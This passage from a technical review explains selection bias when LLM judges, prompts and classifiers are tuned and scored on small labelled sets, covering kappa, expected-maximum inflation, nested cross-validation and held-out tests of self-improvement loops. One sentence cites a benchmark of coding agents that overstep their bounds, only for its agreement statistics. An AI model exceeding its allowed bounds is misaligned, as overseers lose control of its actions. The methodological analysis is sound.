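# Selection Bias in the Reported Performance of Evaluators Tuned on Small Development Sets

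## Why the best score in a search is too high

An evaluator is anything that scores or judges the outputs of other systems and that its developers can adjust. The most familiar kind is the LLM judge, a large language model prompted to grade an answer or choose between two. Scoring rubrics, learned metrics and the reward models used to train language models are also evaluators. Developers rely on evaluators because human grading is slow and expensive. For example, *AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes LLM judges at Meta that help decide which AI-written code changes reach a human reviewer.

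Developers usually check an evaluator against a small set of hand-labelled items, and they often use the same labels to tune it. They try several versions, keep the one that agrees best with the labels, and report that agreement as the evaluator's quality. On average the reported number is too high, even if everyone is honest and no version had access to the labels. Statisticians call this overestimation selection bias, or the winner's curse.

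### Agreement with human labels

The simplest measure of agreement is accuracy, the share of items on which the evaluator's verdict matches the label. Accuracy is misleading when most items have the same label. In one of Shahidi and colleagues' test sets, 72 of the 85 code changes passed a hidden set of software tests and 13 failed. An evaluator that passed every change without reading it would be 85% accurate on that set.

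Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write $P_o$ for the observed share of agreements, and $P_e$ for the share that two raters would reach by chance if each kept to their usual mix of verdicts but ignored the items. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

so perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Suppose a judge and a human each pass 25 of 50 answers, and they agree on 40. Chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.60. Now suppose each passes 40 of the 50, and they again agree on 40. Accuracy is still 0.80, but chance agreement has risen to 0.68 and kappa is only about 0.38.

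Published results show similar gaps between raw agreement and kappa. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, cites one dataset with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their bounds, some judges have kappas near or below zero despite high raw agreement, largely because violations are so rare that $P_e$ is close to 1 and a few disagreements are enough to lower kappa that far. Shahidi and colleagues use Scott's pi, a measure closely related to kappa, on which the pass-everything judge scores −0.08 instead of 85%.

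### The tuning loop

hamel.dev's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a practitioner's guide that draws on work with over 30 companies, has the loop in a flow chart: build a judge, test it against a domain expert, and if the agreement is not acceptable, refine the prompt and test again. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, work through a case in which a language model rates how specific students' study goals are. On ten conversations the first prompt reached an agreement of 0.222 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure. The developers looked at the disagreements, saw that the model rated goals too generously, and revised the prompt until alpha stood at 0.894. They recommend this kind of refinement, and they also warn against reporting agreement on the labels that guided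 it.

Software can run the loop without a person. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) tests several methods for maintaining LLM judges. In one of them, a stronger model writes twelve new scoring rubrics, six from scratch and six as revisions of the current one. The software scores all twelve, plus the unchanged prompt, on one shared batch of labelled items and keeps the highest scorer. It therefore chooses the best of 13 candidates on a single development set, the labelled items that developers use to write candidates, compare them, choose among them or decide when to stop.

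These sets can be tiny. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) uses 30 labelled samples, 20 to optimise the judge and 10 to check it. On those 10, the judge's alignment with the human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.86 after optimisation. On one dimension, completeness, the only change was that one-step disagreements fell from seven to five.

### The expected maximum

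A single judge's true accuracy is the rate at which it would agree with the labels over an endless supply of similar items. Its score on $n$ items is that accuracy plus sampling error, which depends on which items happen to be in the set. The error averages zero, so a single judge's score is noisy but unbiased. The typical size of the error, called the standard error, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ for a true accuracy of $p$. For a judge with $p = 0.80$ and 50 labels, this is about 0.057, so the judge will quite often score 0.74 or 0.86.

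Now take 16 judges, each with a true accuracy of exactly 0.80, and let their errors be independent. The developer reports the highest of the 16 scores. Since every score is 0.80 plus an error, the highest is 0.80 plus the largest of 16 errors, and the largest of 16 errors is almost never negative. If the errors follow a bell curve, the average of the largest one is the standard error times a constant that depends only on the number of candidates. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the constant as 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16. So the expected score of the winner is

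$$0.80 + 1.77 \times 0.057 \approx 0.90$$

(The bell curve slightly overestimates the top score. An exact calculation with whole numbers of correct labels gives 0.894.) The winner appears to be ten points better than it is, even though all the judges in the pool are equally good.

With 500 labels, the standard error falls to about 0.018 and the best of 16 scores about 0.83. The winner gets about 16 extra labels right by luck out of 500, compared with about 5 out of 50. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves the general result that the winner's lucky surplus grows with the square root of the number of items, so the surplus per item shrinks in proportion to one over that square root. Ten times as many labels therefore cut the bias to a little under a third, and cutting it to a tenth would take a hundred times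 as many.

The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 4 to 16 candidates raises the constant from 1.03 to 1.77, and for large numbers of candidates the constant grows only about as fast as the square root of the logarithm of that number. Trying a handful of prompts therefore already introduces much of the bias of a long search.

Reporting kappa instead of accuracy does not remove the bias, which is larger on the kappa scale. If chance agreement is treated as fixed, the error in kappa is the error in accuracy divided by $1 - P_e$. In the balanced example above, with 50 labels, the standard error of kappa is therefore about 0.11, and the best of 16 judges, each with a true kappa of 0.60, would score about 0.80. In the skewed example, the standard error is about 0.18, and the best of 16 judges, each with a true kappa of 0.38, would score around 0.69.

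### Shared errors and real differences

The worked example assumes independent errors and equal quality, but neither assumption holds in most real searches. Relaxing them mostly shrinks the bias, with one exception.

The judges compared in a search are nearly always scored on the same items, so if the 50 items happen to be easy, every judge scores high. Each judge's error can be split into a part that all the judges share and a part of its own. The shared part averages zero and moves every score equally, so it cannot affect which judge wins. Selection acts only on the individual parts. If the errors of every pair of judges have correlation $\rho$, the expected-maximum formula still holds when multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$.

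The more alike the candidates are, the larger $\rho$ is. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured this similarity for 66 image classifiers, which, like candidate evaluators, had been compared on a shared labelled set. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. For equally accurate models, that is a correlation of about 0.6. Sixteen judges as alike as those classifiers would have an expected best score of about 0.86 instead of 0.90. Rewordings of one prompt for one language model are probably even more alike, but candidates would be less alike if the search also varied the underlying model or the grading scale.

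Real differences in quality between candidates also reduce the inflation. If one candidate is far better than the others, it wins regardless of luck, and its score carries only its own error, which averages zero. More generally, the winner's error cannot exceed the largest error in the pool, which is the amount selection would add to the top score if all candidates were equally good. De la Pena and colleagues prove that the gap between the top score and the best candidate's true performance is also greatest, on average, when all candidates are equally good. The equal-quality figure is thus an upper bound for a given number of candidates with given errors. A reader who knows only that someone tried 16 prompts on 50 labels can assume that, at accuracies near 0.80, selection alone would inflate the top score by at most about ten points on average.

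The bound is an average over all searches, including those in which nothing beat the starting version, whereas the searches people write up are those that ended in a change. In a simple case from Hu and Tang, a single proposal is truly worse than the current version by one standard error of the measured difference, and the loop accepts it only if it scores better. The measurement error averages zero over all such trials but 1.53 standard errors among the accepted ones, because a harmful change can score better only when the error favors it. For a change with no true effect, the average among accepted trials is about 0.80. So in a loop that mostly proposes harmful changes, the score of each accepted change can be inflated more than the equal-quality calculation suggests.

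### Four causes of a falling score

Suppose a judge scores 0.90 in development and 0.82 on data collected later. Selection bias is one possible explanation for the drop. People often call selection bias "overfitting", but they also use that word for several other problems, which have different remedies.

The arithmetic above concerns inflation, which is the development-set score minus the score on held-out items. Held-out items are labelled items that played no part in writing the prompts, choosing among them or deciding when to stop. Some developers report a gain over the starting version instead of a score. Hu and Tang call the gain measured on the development set minus the gain on held-out items the overstatement, and it equals the final version's inflation minus the starting version's. If someone had already tuned the starting prompt on the same labels, its score is inflated too, so the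 overstatement of the gain will be smaller than the inflation of the final score.

Choosing a worse candidate is a separate harm. In the worked example it cannot happen, since all 16 judges are equal: the report is ten points too high and the choice costs nothing. But let one judge have a true accuracy of 0.80 and another 0.76. With independent errors, the worse one comes out ahead on 50 labels more than a quarter of the time. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, keep the two harms apart with separate definitions. They call the gap between validation and true error "meta-overfitting", and they reserve "overtuning" for the case where an earlier leader of the search was truly better than the current one. Their data come from the tuning of ordinary machine-learning models, not evaluators. After setting aside runs where tuning barely improved anything,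 they found no overtuning in about 60% of runs, while in about 10% the search ended with a configuration truly worse than the first one tried. What carries over is that a noisy score can pick the wrong version; the percentages need not. (Cawley and Talbot's 2010 work on kernel classifiers treats the same trouble as over-fitting the selection criterion.)

Schneider and colleagues argue that the inflated report is the less important of the two problems, since a search uses validation scores mainly to rank configurations and the absolute scores do not matter. That is reasonable for a classifier that its developers will test again anyway. It is less convincing for an evaluator, because people use the absolute score to decide whether the evaluator can stand in for human graders.

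A developer can also overfit while writing the candidate prompts, before comparing them. Suppose the developer reads the items on which the judge disagreed with the expert and adds a rule for each. The next prompt fits those items better for reasons that may not apply to others, so the error in its score no longer averages zero, even if it is the only candidate. The expected-maximum formula does not cover this case. Mania and colleagues note that, in the worst case, the bias from adaptive choices can grow with the square root of the number of candidates, whereas the bias from a fixed list grows with the square root of the logarithm of that number. They also note that popular image benchmarks have been far from that worst case. Schneider and colleagues describe a study by Schröder and others on 64 datasets, in which larger validation sets reduced the bias from picking the winner, but the bias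 from adapting to earlier scores could persist. Fang and colleagues propose splitting the labels: 10–20% to read and revise against freely, 40–60% to compare a frozen list of prompts, and the remaining 20–30% for one final score.

Finally, the items themselves may have changed. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) give the standard analysis, which writes the difference between an old and a new test score as the sum of three terms: an adaptivity gap, which comes from fitting the old items; a distribution gap, which comes from differences in the kind of item; and sampling error on the new set. They then rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks as faithfully as they could. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11 to 14 points. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, rather than that the models had overfitted the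 old ones over a decade of reuse. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point of progress on the old images went with more than a point on the new ones. If the later models had merely fitted the old images, their lead should have shrunk.

Evaluators run into the same thing, and faster, because the systems they grade keep changing. Kleinkop and colleagues call it judge drift when a judge loses agreement with its human standard because the cases it sees have changed, even if the judge has not. Shahidi and colleagues have a striking instance, though a very small one. They recalibrated a judge after the coding agent it graded had moved to a new workflow. On 17 current code changes that played no part in tuning, Scott's pi rose from 0.16 for the old judge to 0.51 for the new one. On 16 changes from the older workflow it went the other way, from 0.50 to −0.02. Selection cannot explain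 the new judge's collapse on the older changes, because they were likewise no part of its selection. (The old judge's 0.50 is harder to read, since its developers had tuned it on changes from that earlier workflow.)

When a single evaluator scores lower on held-out items than on its development set, no calculation can separate the effect of fitting from the effect of changing the items. The practical solution is to draw the held-out items at random from the same pool as the development set. Both sets then have the same distribution, so the drop reflects only fitting and noise.

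### Best-so-far curves

Many papers and dashboards plot the progress of a search as the highest development-set score reached so far. This curve cannot fall, because a version that scores lower does not replace the current best. It will usually rise even if no proposal helps. In the worked example, the expected best score after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 judges is 0.80, 0.83, 0.86, 0.88 and 0.90. These quick gains followed by a plateau look like learning, but the true accuracy is 0.80 throughout. The curve flattens because each new judge has to beat a best score that luck has already raised.

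If the proposals are harmful, the true performance can fall while the record shows only gains. Hu and Tang prove this for a loop that draws fresh items each round and whose proposals are all equally bad: every accepted change reports an improvement, and held-out performance drifts steadily down. (They also measured the bias in real loops, where it ran from a few points to about twenty.)

A rising curve can still reflect real improvement. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, plot such curves for robot-control software, which is not an evaluator but is revised under the same keep-if-better rule. On one task, tested on eight scenes with two repetitions of each, the starting version succeeded in 8 of 16 trials (50%). The first revision succeeded in 11 (68.75%) and replaced it. The system rejected the next revision, which scored no better, and a later one succeeded in all 16. The rise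 from 8 to 11 is well within what luck could produce, but the rise from 8 to 16 is not. The curve alone does not distinguish lucky gains from real ones, but a second run of the same frozen version again gave 100%. This repeat run guards against lucky execution, although it does not show how far the software had come to fit those particular scenes.

### What makes an estimate unselected

An unselected held-out estimate is the score of a candidate that the developers fixed in advance, measured on held-out items and reported regardless of the result. If the developers used those items to decide when to stop revising, the final score partly reflects luck, because they were more likely to stop after a lucky score. If they score five finalists on the held-out items and report the best, they are selecting again, and the expected-maximum formula applies with five candidates. If a disappointing result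 leads them to revise the prompt and score it on the same items again, the held-out set has become a development set.

The last condition is the easiest to break without noticing because it concerns unpublished results. A team that publishes its held-out score only when the score is good has selected on that score, even if it tested only one candidate.

An unselected estimate is right on average but not necessarily precise. For a judge with a true accuracy of 0.80, an estimate from 50 held-out labels has a standard error of 0.057, so errors of up to about eleven points in either direction are normal. Shahidi and colleagues measured a gain of 0.35 in Scott's pi on 17 untouched code changes, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.74. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last versions on 64 items never used for selection removed the average bias in a loop's reported gain, but single estimates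 were still off by about 6 points.

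## Kernel classifiers and the 2010 account of selection bias

Machine-learning researchers had measured this bias long before anyone prompted a language model to grade answers. The usual reference is Cawley and Talbot's *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (2010). Its models are small classifiers rather than evaluators, and they sort items into two classes using a few numerical features. But researchers tune these classifiers on a limited set of labels and then report their performance, as they do with language-model judges.

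Such a classifier learns in two stages, which Guyon, Saffari and colleagues (2010), in *Model Selection*, call the first and second levels of inference. The first stage, training, sets the classifier's weights. The second sets the hyper-parameters, a few settings that training doesn't change, such as how heavily to penalise complicated solutions and how far each example's influence reaches (the kernel width). People usually choose these by cross-validation. They split the labelled items into several parts, train on all but one, score on the part left out, repeat this for each part, and average the scores. They then keep the settings with the best average, which is the selection criterion. For a tuned judge, the criterion is the development-set score, and the prompt takes the place of the settings.

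### Driving the criterion down

Cawley and Talbot first used an artificial problem for which they could calculate a classifier's true error. The problem has two overlapping classes of points in a plane, so no classifier can have an error rate below about 12.4%. With 4,096 training items and settings tuned on the true error, their classifier reached 12.5%, so it was capable of a nearly optimal solution.

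They then drew 1,000 small datasets of 64 items each. On each one they adjusted the settings step by step to reduce the four-fold cross-validation error, and they computed the true error at each step. Averaged over the 1,000 datasets, the cross-validation error fell throughout. The true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because the later steps were fitting quirks of the 64 items. This happened even though every score in the search came from items left out of training, because the settings were adjusted to improve those same scores.

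They found the same pattern on 13 standard benchmark datasets, some real and some artificial, using 100 random divisions into training and test items for each (20 for two of them). The simple version of the classifier had two settings, one of which was a single kernel width for all features, while the flexible version had a separate width for each feature. The simple version is a special case of the flexible one, so with perfect tuning the flexible one could never do worse. In the table, each arrow runs from the simple version to the flexible one, and the criterion is a sum of squared errors on left-out items.

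| Dataset | Training items | Settings tuned | Criterion (lower is better) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 170 | 2 → 14 | 42.6 → 37.0 | 16.7% → 22.8% |
| Breast cancer | 200 | 2 → 10 | 70.6 → 66.8 | 26.7% → 28.8% |
| Waveform | 400 | 2 → 22 | 61.7 → 56.4 | 9.8% → 11.8% |
| Image | 1,300 | 2 → 19 | 74.1 → 44.5 | 3.0% → 2.2% |

The flexible version scored better on the criterion in all four cases but had worse test error in three. It was significantly worse on seven of the 13 datasets and significantly better on only one, Image, which had the most training items. Cawley and Talbot found much the same result with Gaussian-process classifiers, whose settings they tuned by a Bayesian criterion that leaves no items out, so the problem is not specific to cross-validation.

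### Bias and variance of a criterion

Write $G(\theta)$ for the true performance with settings $\theta$, and $g(\theta; D)$ for the estimate that the criterion gives on a dataset $D$. The expected squared error of the estimate has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[(g(\theta;D)-G(\theta))^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}_D[g(\theta;D)]-G(\theta)\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}_D\big[(g(\theta;D)-\mathbb{E}_{D'}[g(\theta;D')])^2\big]$$

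The first part is the squared bias, which is zero if the criterion is right on average over datasets. The second is the variance, which measures how much the estimate varies between datasets. "Unbiased" here refers to settings fixed in advance, so the score of the selected setting can still be too high.

Researchers often recommended leave-one-out cross-validation, which leaves out a single item at a time, because it is almost unbiased. Cawley and Talbot argue that low variance matters at least as much. To find good settings, the criterion must peak near the truly best ones, but the height of the peak can be wrong. A developer can still pick the best candidate if every score is five points too low. But because the developer has only one sample, scores that are right on average but swing by ten points from sample to sample often lead to a different choice.

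They showed this by training on a fixed set of 256 items and choosing the settings on separate random sets of 64. Averaged over 100 such sets, the criterion looked almost identical to the true error at every setting. But the optimum varied widely between individual sets, and the resulting classifiers ranged from badly underfitted to badly overfitted. When each random set had 256 items, the chosen settings clustered near the true optimum and fewer classifiers were badly fitted.

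*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) gives an example using LLM prompts that check whether evidence supports a claim. Two tuned versions each got 16 of the 24 development items right, but their scores differed by 8.34 points on 120 held-out items. The standard error of a score on 24 items is nearly ten points, so the search could not reliably detect a gap of that size.

Cawley and Talbot's argument also suggests that a large set of slightly flawed labels could be better for choosing a judge prompt than a small set of perfect ones. This holds only if the flaws affect all candidate prompts equally. Labels written by a language model, for instance, would probably favor prompts that make the judge imitate that model.

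### Biased and unbiased protocols

To measure the effect on reported results, Cawley and Talbot compared evaluation protocols. In the unbiased "internal" protocol, the researcher tunes afresh for each division of the data, using only that division's training items. In the "external" protocol, the researcher tunes once on all the data, often as a preliminary study, and then runs ten-fold cross-validation with those settings fixed, so every test item has already influenced the settings.

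The external protocol gave a lower error on all 13 datasets, significantly so on 11. The largest gap was 1.19 points, on breast cancer (26.3% against 27.5%). On a thyroid dataset the error was 3.7% instead of 4.3%, an understatement of about an eighth. The other gaps were about 0.3 points or less. All of these gaps are far below the ten points in the earlier example of 16 judges, but most of these datasets have many more than 50 items, and neighboring settings produce nearly identical classifiers. The gaps are still about as large as the usual differences between competing classifiers, so they can change how classifiers rank.

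A third protocol had become common for these datasets because it saved computing time. Researchers tuned on the first five divisions, then used the median of each setting for all 100. Under the internal protocol, three kinds of classifier were statistically indistinguishable. When Cawley and Talbot used the median protocol for one of them and kept the internal protocol for the other two, that one performed significantly better than both.

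Items used for tuning in one division turn up as test items in another, but this leakage does not fully explain the bias, which persisted on artificial data where no item appeared twice. The median of five tuning runs varies less than a single run, so the reported score was for a better-tuned classifier than someone who tunes once would get. A team would make the same mistake with a judge if it merged the results of five prompt searches for its report and then ran only one search for each new customer.

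Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, tuned classifiers on pure noise. Each dataset had 40 items in two equal classes, with 6,000 random features unrelated to the class, so the true error was always 50%. The tuned classifiers' cross-validation error averaged 37.8% for one type of classifier and 41.7% for another. In more than a fifth of the datasets, this error was over 20 points too low.

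### Nested cross-validation

The remedy in both papers is to put the whole choosing procedure inside a second cross-validation. With 100 labelled items and five outer folds, it goes like this:

1. Divide the items at random into five outer folds of 20, and set one fold aside.
2. Run the inner loop on the other 80 items. Cross-validate every combination of settings within those 80, keep the best combination, and retrain with it on all 80.
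3. Score the resulting model once on the 20 items set aside.
4. Repeat with each of the other four folds set aside, and average the five scores. This average is the number to report.
5. Run the choosing procedure once more on all 100 items to get the model for actual use.

(The idea is older than the name. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* traces it to a scheme that Stone called "cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice".)

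On Varma and Simon's pure-noise data, the nested estimate of error averaged 54.2%, compared with 37.8% for ordinary cross-validation. They attribute the slight pessimism to training on 39 items instead of 40, but that seems wrong because more training data cannot help on pure noise. A likelier cause is that leaving one item out of a balanced set leaves its class one item short, which tilts the classifier toward the other class.

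The model from step 5 is not among the five models that produced the score. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* notes that, in general, a cross-validated error describes the algorithm that builds the model and not any specific model. Tuning may even select different settings in different outer folds. So a nested score of 0.82 for a judge would mean that this way of tuning, given about 80 labels of this kind, produces judges that are right 82% of the time on average. The judge in use could be better or worse.

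The second loop is not always necessary. Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, compared nested with ordinary ("flat") cross-validation for choosing among 12 algorithms on 115 datasets. The two methods selected the same algorithm 62% of the time, and where they differed, the loss in accuracy was generally too small to matter. Wainer and Cawley limit this conclusion to algorithms with few settings (theirs had at most three) and to people who want to choose an algorithm rather than publish a comparison. Gradient boosting, the algorithm with the most settings, ranked first under flat cross-validation but third under nested.

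The outer loop changes some reported scores much more than others. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used it to check probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations to tell correct statements from incorrect ones. For one model, the area under the ROC curve (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.905 with nesting and 0.910 without; for another, the nested score was higher. The inner loop chose among only ten closely related versions, so luck could do little to raise the selected version's score. *LLM-Based Embeddings for Program Analysis and Optimization* (2026), which studies classifiers of program code, reinterpreted its nested runs as flat ones. The best accuracy rose from 92.06% to 95.04% on one set of labels and from 88.38% to 92.28% on another, but these figures come from the luckiest split and are not averages.

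In that code dataset, the same source code could also land on both sides of a split. Nested cross-validation cannot fix this. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) also lists wrong labels and unrepresentative data among the problems that nested cross-validation cannot fix. For a judge, all answers to one question, or all turns of one conversation, should be in the same fold.

### What changes when the setting is a prompt

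The main warning applies to tuned judges, which usually have few labels and many settings. The 64 items on which the true error turned upward would be an ordinary development set for a judge, and a prompt can vary in far more ways than a kernel with 14 settings. The figure of 30 to 40 steps does not carry over, because a language model that writes prompts mostly proposes sensible instructions and so probably fits noise more slowly than a numerical optimiser.

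The first level of inference is missing because nobody trains any weights. Fang and colleagues point out that a fixed prompt normally gives an item the same verdict whichever fold the item is in, so nested cross-validation offers less than it does for trained models, even though the selection bias remains. Ten-fold cross-validation of a finished prompt is therefore pointless, because the average accuracy over ten equal folds is the accuracy on the whole development set, with the same selection bias. For a fixed list of prompts, the outer loop needs no extra model calls, since each prompt can be scored once on every item and those scores reused to choose a prompt on some items and report its accuracy on others.

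This shortcut fails when the candidates depend on the labels. *SPEAR* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tunes judge prompts using a language model that runs code over the judge's errors on one set of labels, looks for patterns, and uses them to write the next prompt. Each outer fold would then lead to different prompts, so Fang and colleagues' objection no longer applies. The whole search has to run again for each fold, with that fold hidden from both the model that writes the prompts and the step that ranks them.

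*The Price of Choosing Examples* (Li and Long, 2026) gives a bound that shows why this dependence matters. If a prompt-building process uses $k$ labelled items, and its final record contains information $I$ about them, the average inflation is at most $\sqrt{I/(2k)}$. When the process chooses one of $M$ fixed prompts, $I$ is at most $\ln M$. For 16 prompts and 50 items, the bound is about 17 points, looser than the ten-point figure because it makes fewer assumptions. Information from successive rounds adds up, so four rounds of choosing among 16 prompts double the bound to 33 points. This assumes that the writer of each new batch knows only which prompts won earlier. A writer that reads the items can copy details of them into the prompt, and the bound soon becomes so loose that it rules out almost no level of inflation. Scoring a prompt on fresh held-out items does not increase $I$.

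Nested cross-validation requires additional computation. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) gives the number of model fits as outer folds times inner folds times configurations tried, so five outer folds, four inner folds and 100 configurations require 2,000 fits. Small classifiers train quickly, and Cawley and Talbot ran all their experiments on one workstation.

A prompt search has no weights to refit, so the inner folds can be dropped. That leaves one complete search per outer fold, plus one for the final prompt. Lu and colleagues report about 16.2 million input tokens and 30 minutes for one search on a single judge. Five outer folds and the final run would take about 97 million tokens, and three hours if run one after another. With GEPA, a rival optimiser, the same six runs would take about 77 million tokens and nearly five hours. A team could do this before a major release, but perhaps not at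 every recalibration.

The outer loop of nested cross-validation is not really possible when a person revises the prompt by hand, because a developer who has read the errors in one fold cannot forget them before starting on the next. A hand-tuned judge therefore needs test labels that its developer has never seen.

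## Self-improvement loops scored on 600 hidden items

A team with plenty of labels can hide a large set of items from the search and score the search's results on them. This measures selection bias more directly than nested cross-validation does. Hu and Tang did this with 600 hidden items in several hundred runs of prompt-tuning loops, so they could compare the gain in each loop's own records with its actual gain.

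The candidates in these loops are task instructions, not evaluators. In most runs, a small Qwen model writes new versions of its own instruction. On TREC, it sorts questions into 50 categories by the kind of answer they need, and on Banking77, it sorts bank customers' messages into 77 types of request. On GSM8K, it solves school-level math word problems.

The same selection bias applies to a judge prompt that sorts outputs into "pass" and "fail". Such a prompt is also an instruction to a fixed model, each verdict either matches a label or does not, and the developer keeps the version with the most matches. The bias is calculated only from these matches and mismatches. The size of the real gains may differ, because two possible verdicts leave less room for confusion than 77, and human labels of quality are probably less consistent than the labels in these datasets.

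### How much of a winner's lead is real

In each generation of the loop, the model receives the current instruction, a task description and four inputs it got wrong, and writes four rewrites of the instruction. The software scores the rewrites on $n$ development items and replaces the current instruction with the best one if it scores higher (greedy acceptance). All 20 generations use the same $n$ items.

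The measured gain of rewrite $k$ is

$$\hat\Delta_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[r_k(x_i) - r_0(x_i)\big]$$

where $r_k(x_i)$ is 1 if the rewrite gets item $x_i$ right and 0 if not, and $r_0$ is the same for the current instruction. Items that both get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing. If a rewrite changes the result on 15% of items and is no better on balance, the standard error of its measured gain is $\sqrt{0.15/n}$, which is 5.5 points with 50 items and 9.7 with 16.

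Hu and Tang split the measured gain into three parts:

$$\hat\Delta_k = \Delta_k + c + \eta_k$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the true gain, $c$ is the shared error and $\eta_k$ is the rewrite's individual error. The rewrites share $c$ mainly because they are all compared with the same current instruction, whose score on these items may be too high or too low by chance. The shared error can change whether the top-scoring rewrite beats the current instruction, but not which rewrite scores highest.

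Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the true gains among the rewrites, and $e$ that of the individual errors. The shrinkage ratio is

$$h^2 = \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

On average, this is the fraction of the winner's measured lead over the average rewrite that is real. The rest is luck. On fresh items the shared error averages zero, so the winner's gain is overstated on average by

$$(1-h^2)\,\kappa\,\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$$

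where $\kappa$ is the expected-maximum constant from the earlier example, 1.03 for four candidates.

Suppose a developer tries four rewrites of a judge prompt on 50 labels, where the true gains have a standard deviation of $s$ = 3 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of $e$ = 4 points. The measured gains then have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the winner measures about 5.2 points above the average rewrite. The shrinkage ratio is 9/25, or 0.36, so about 1.9 points of that lead are real and 3.3 are luck. If the average rewrite is 3 points worse than the current prompt, the winner will appear about 2 points better than the current prompt when it is really about 1 point worse. The 3.3-point overstatement would grow to 6.7 points with 16 labels and shrink to 0.9 with 256.

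Rewrites can realistically do harm on average. Hu and Tang ran some loops in which they scored every rewrite on the 600 held-out items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4 to 39% of later rewrites improved on the instruction they would have replaced. These later rewrites lowered scores by an average of 0.2 to 13.5 points, depending on the model and task.

They tested the formula by picking winners on part of the held-out set and measuring the same winners on the rest. With 16 items, the share of the winner's lead that was real ranged from 1% to 51% across settings. The formula's prediction of this share was off by 6 percentage points on average, mostly because a few catastrophic rewrites keep the true gains from following a bell curve. After an adjustment for acceptance, the formula was also accurate for the first changes that ordinary loops accepted.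 With 16 items, it predicted an overstatement of 9.0 points, and the observed overstatement was 9.1. With 64 items, the figures were 3.8 and 3.2. Predictions for individual settings were less accurate. On Banking77 with 16 items, the formula predicted 7.0 points, and the observed overstatement was 12.9.

### The pre-registered runs

Hu and Tang's first experiments had only three runs per condition and a design flaw. The failures shown to the model came from the development set, so a larger development set gave the model more to learn from as well as a more precise score. For the main study, they took the failures from a separate pool of 256 items, drew a new held-out set of 600 items, and wrote down their hypotheses and tests before the first run.

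The study covers four settings: a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each of the three tasks, and a 7-billion-parameter model on TREC. Each combination of setting, development-set size and acceptance rule had eight runs with different random seeds. The table shows the averages for greedy acceptance after 20 generations, in points.

| Setting | Held-out gain with 16 / 64 / 256 items | Inflation with 16 / 64 / 256 items |
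|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 / 18.5 / 24.2 | 17.3 / 8.0 / 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 / 19.8 / 20.4 | 16.6 / 5.4 / 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 / 0.0 / −0.5 | 13.2 / 5.3 / 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 / −1.1 / 3.1 | 19.6 / 12.2 / 4.9 |

Inflation was 13 to 20 points with 16 development items and 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three settings and just missed significance on Banking77 (p = 0.058). The clearest example of inflation is Banking77 with 16 items, where development-set scores rose by 12.5 points on average while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6.

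Larger development sets also produced better instructions on TREC, but not on GSM8K. The likely reason is that TREC had much more room for improvement. The small model started there at about 10% accuracy, whereas no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points on GSM8K. A more precise score helps a search only if there are real improvements to find. On TREC the loops with 256 items accepted more than twice as many changes as those with 16. With 16 items the smallest possible measured gain is 6.25 points, so the loop can notice a real improvement of two or three points only with some luck. (A later check found 12 TREC questions that also appeared outside the held-out set. Removing them changed none of the conclusions.)

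A follow-up with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, started from a competent instruction that an earlier run had produced. This is closer to how teams usually tune a judge than starting from a single bare sentence. Over eight runs with 16 development items, accuracy on TREC rose by an average of 14.8 points on the development set but fell by 1.5 on held-out items. On Banking77, it rose by 11.7 points on the development set and 0.2 on held-out items. The development set therefore overstated the gain by about as much as in the main study, though here there was almost no real gain. With 256 items, the development set showed gains of 6.0 points on TREC and 3.6 on Banking77, of which 4.6 and 2.0 carried over to held-out items. Hu and Tang added half of these runs after seeing the results of the others, and they treat the combined significance tests as exploratory.

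### GEPA and MIPROv2

These loops keep only one instruction at a time. Widely used prompt optimisers keep many, and Hu and Tang tested two of them with the same kind of held-out set. One is GEPA, which Lu and colleagues also ran as a rival to their own optimiser for judge prompts. As Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe it, the procedure divides the development data into a feedback pool and a validation set and then repeats these steps:

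1. For each validation item, find the candidates with the highest score on that item. Discard candidates that another one dominates, meaning that it does at least as well on every item and better on some. Draw a parent at random from the rest, favoring those that lead on the most items.
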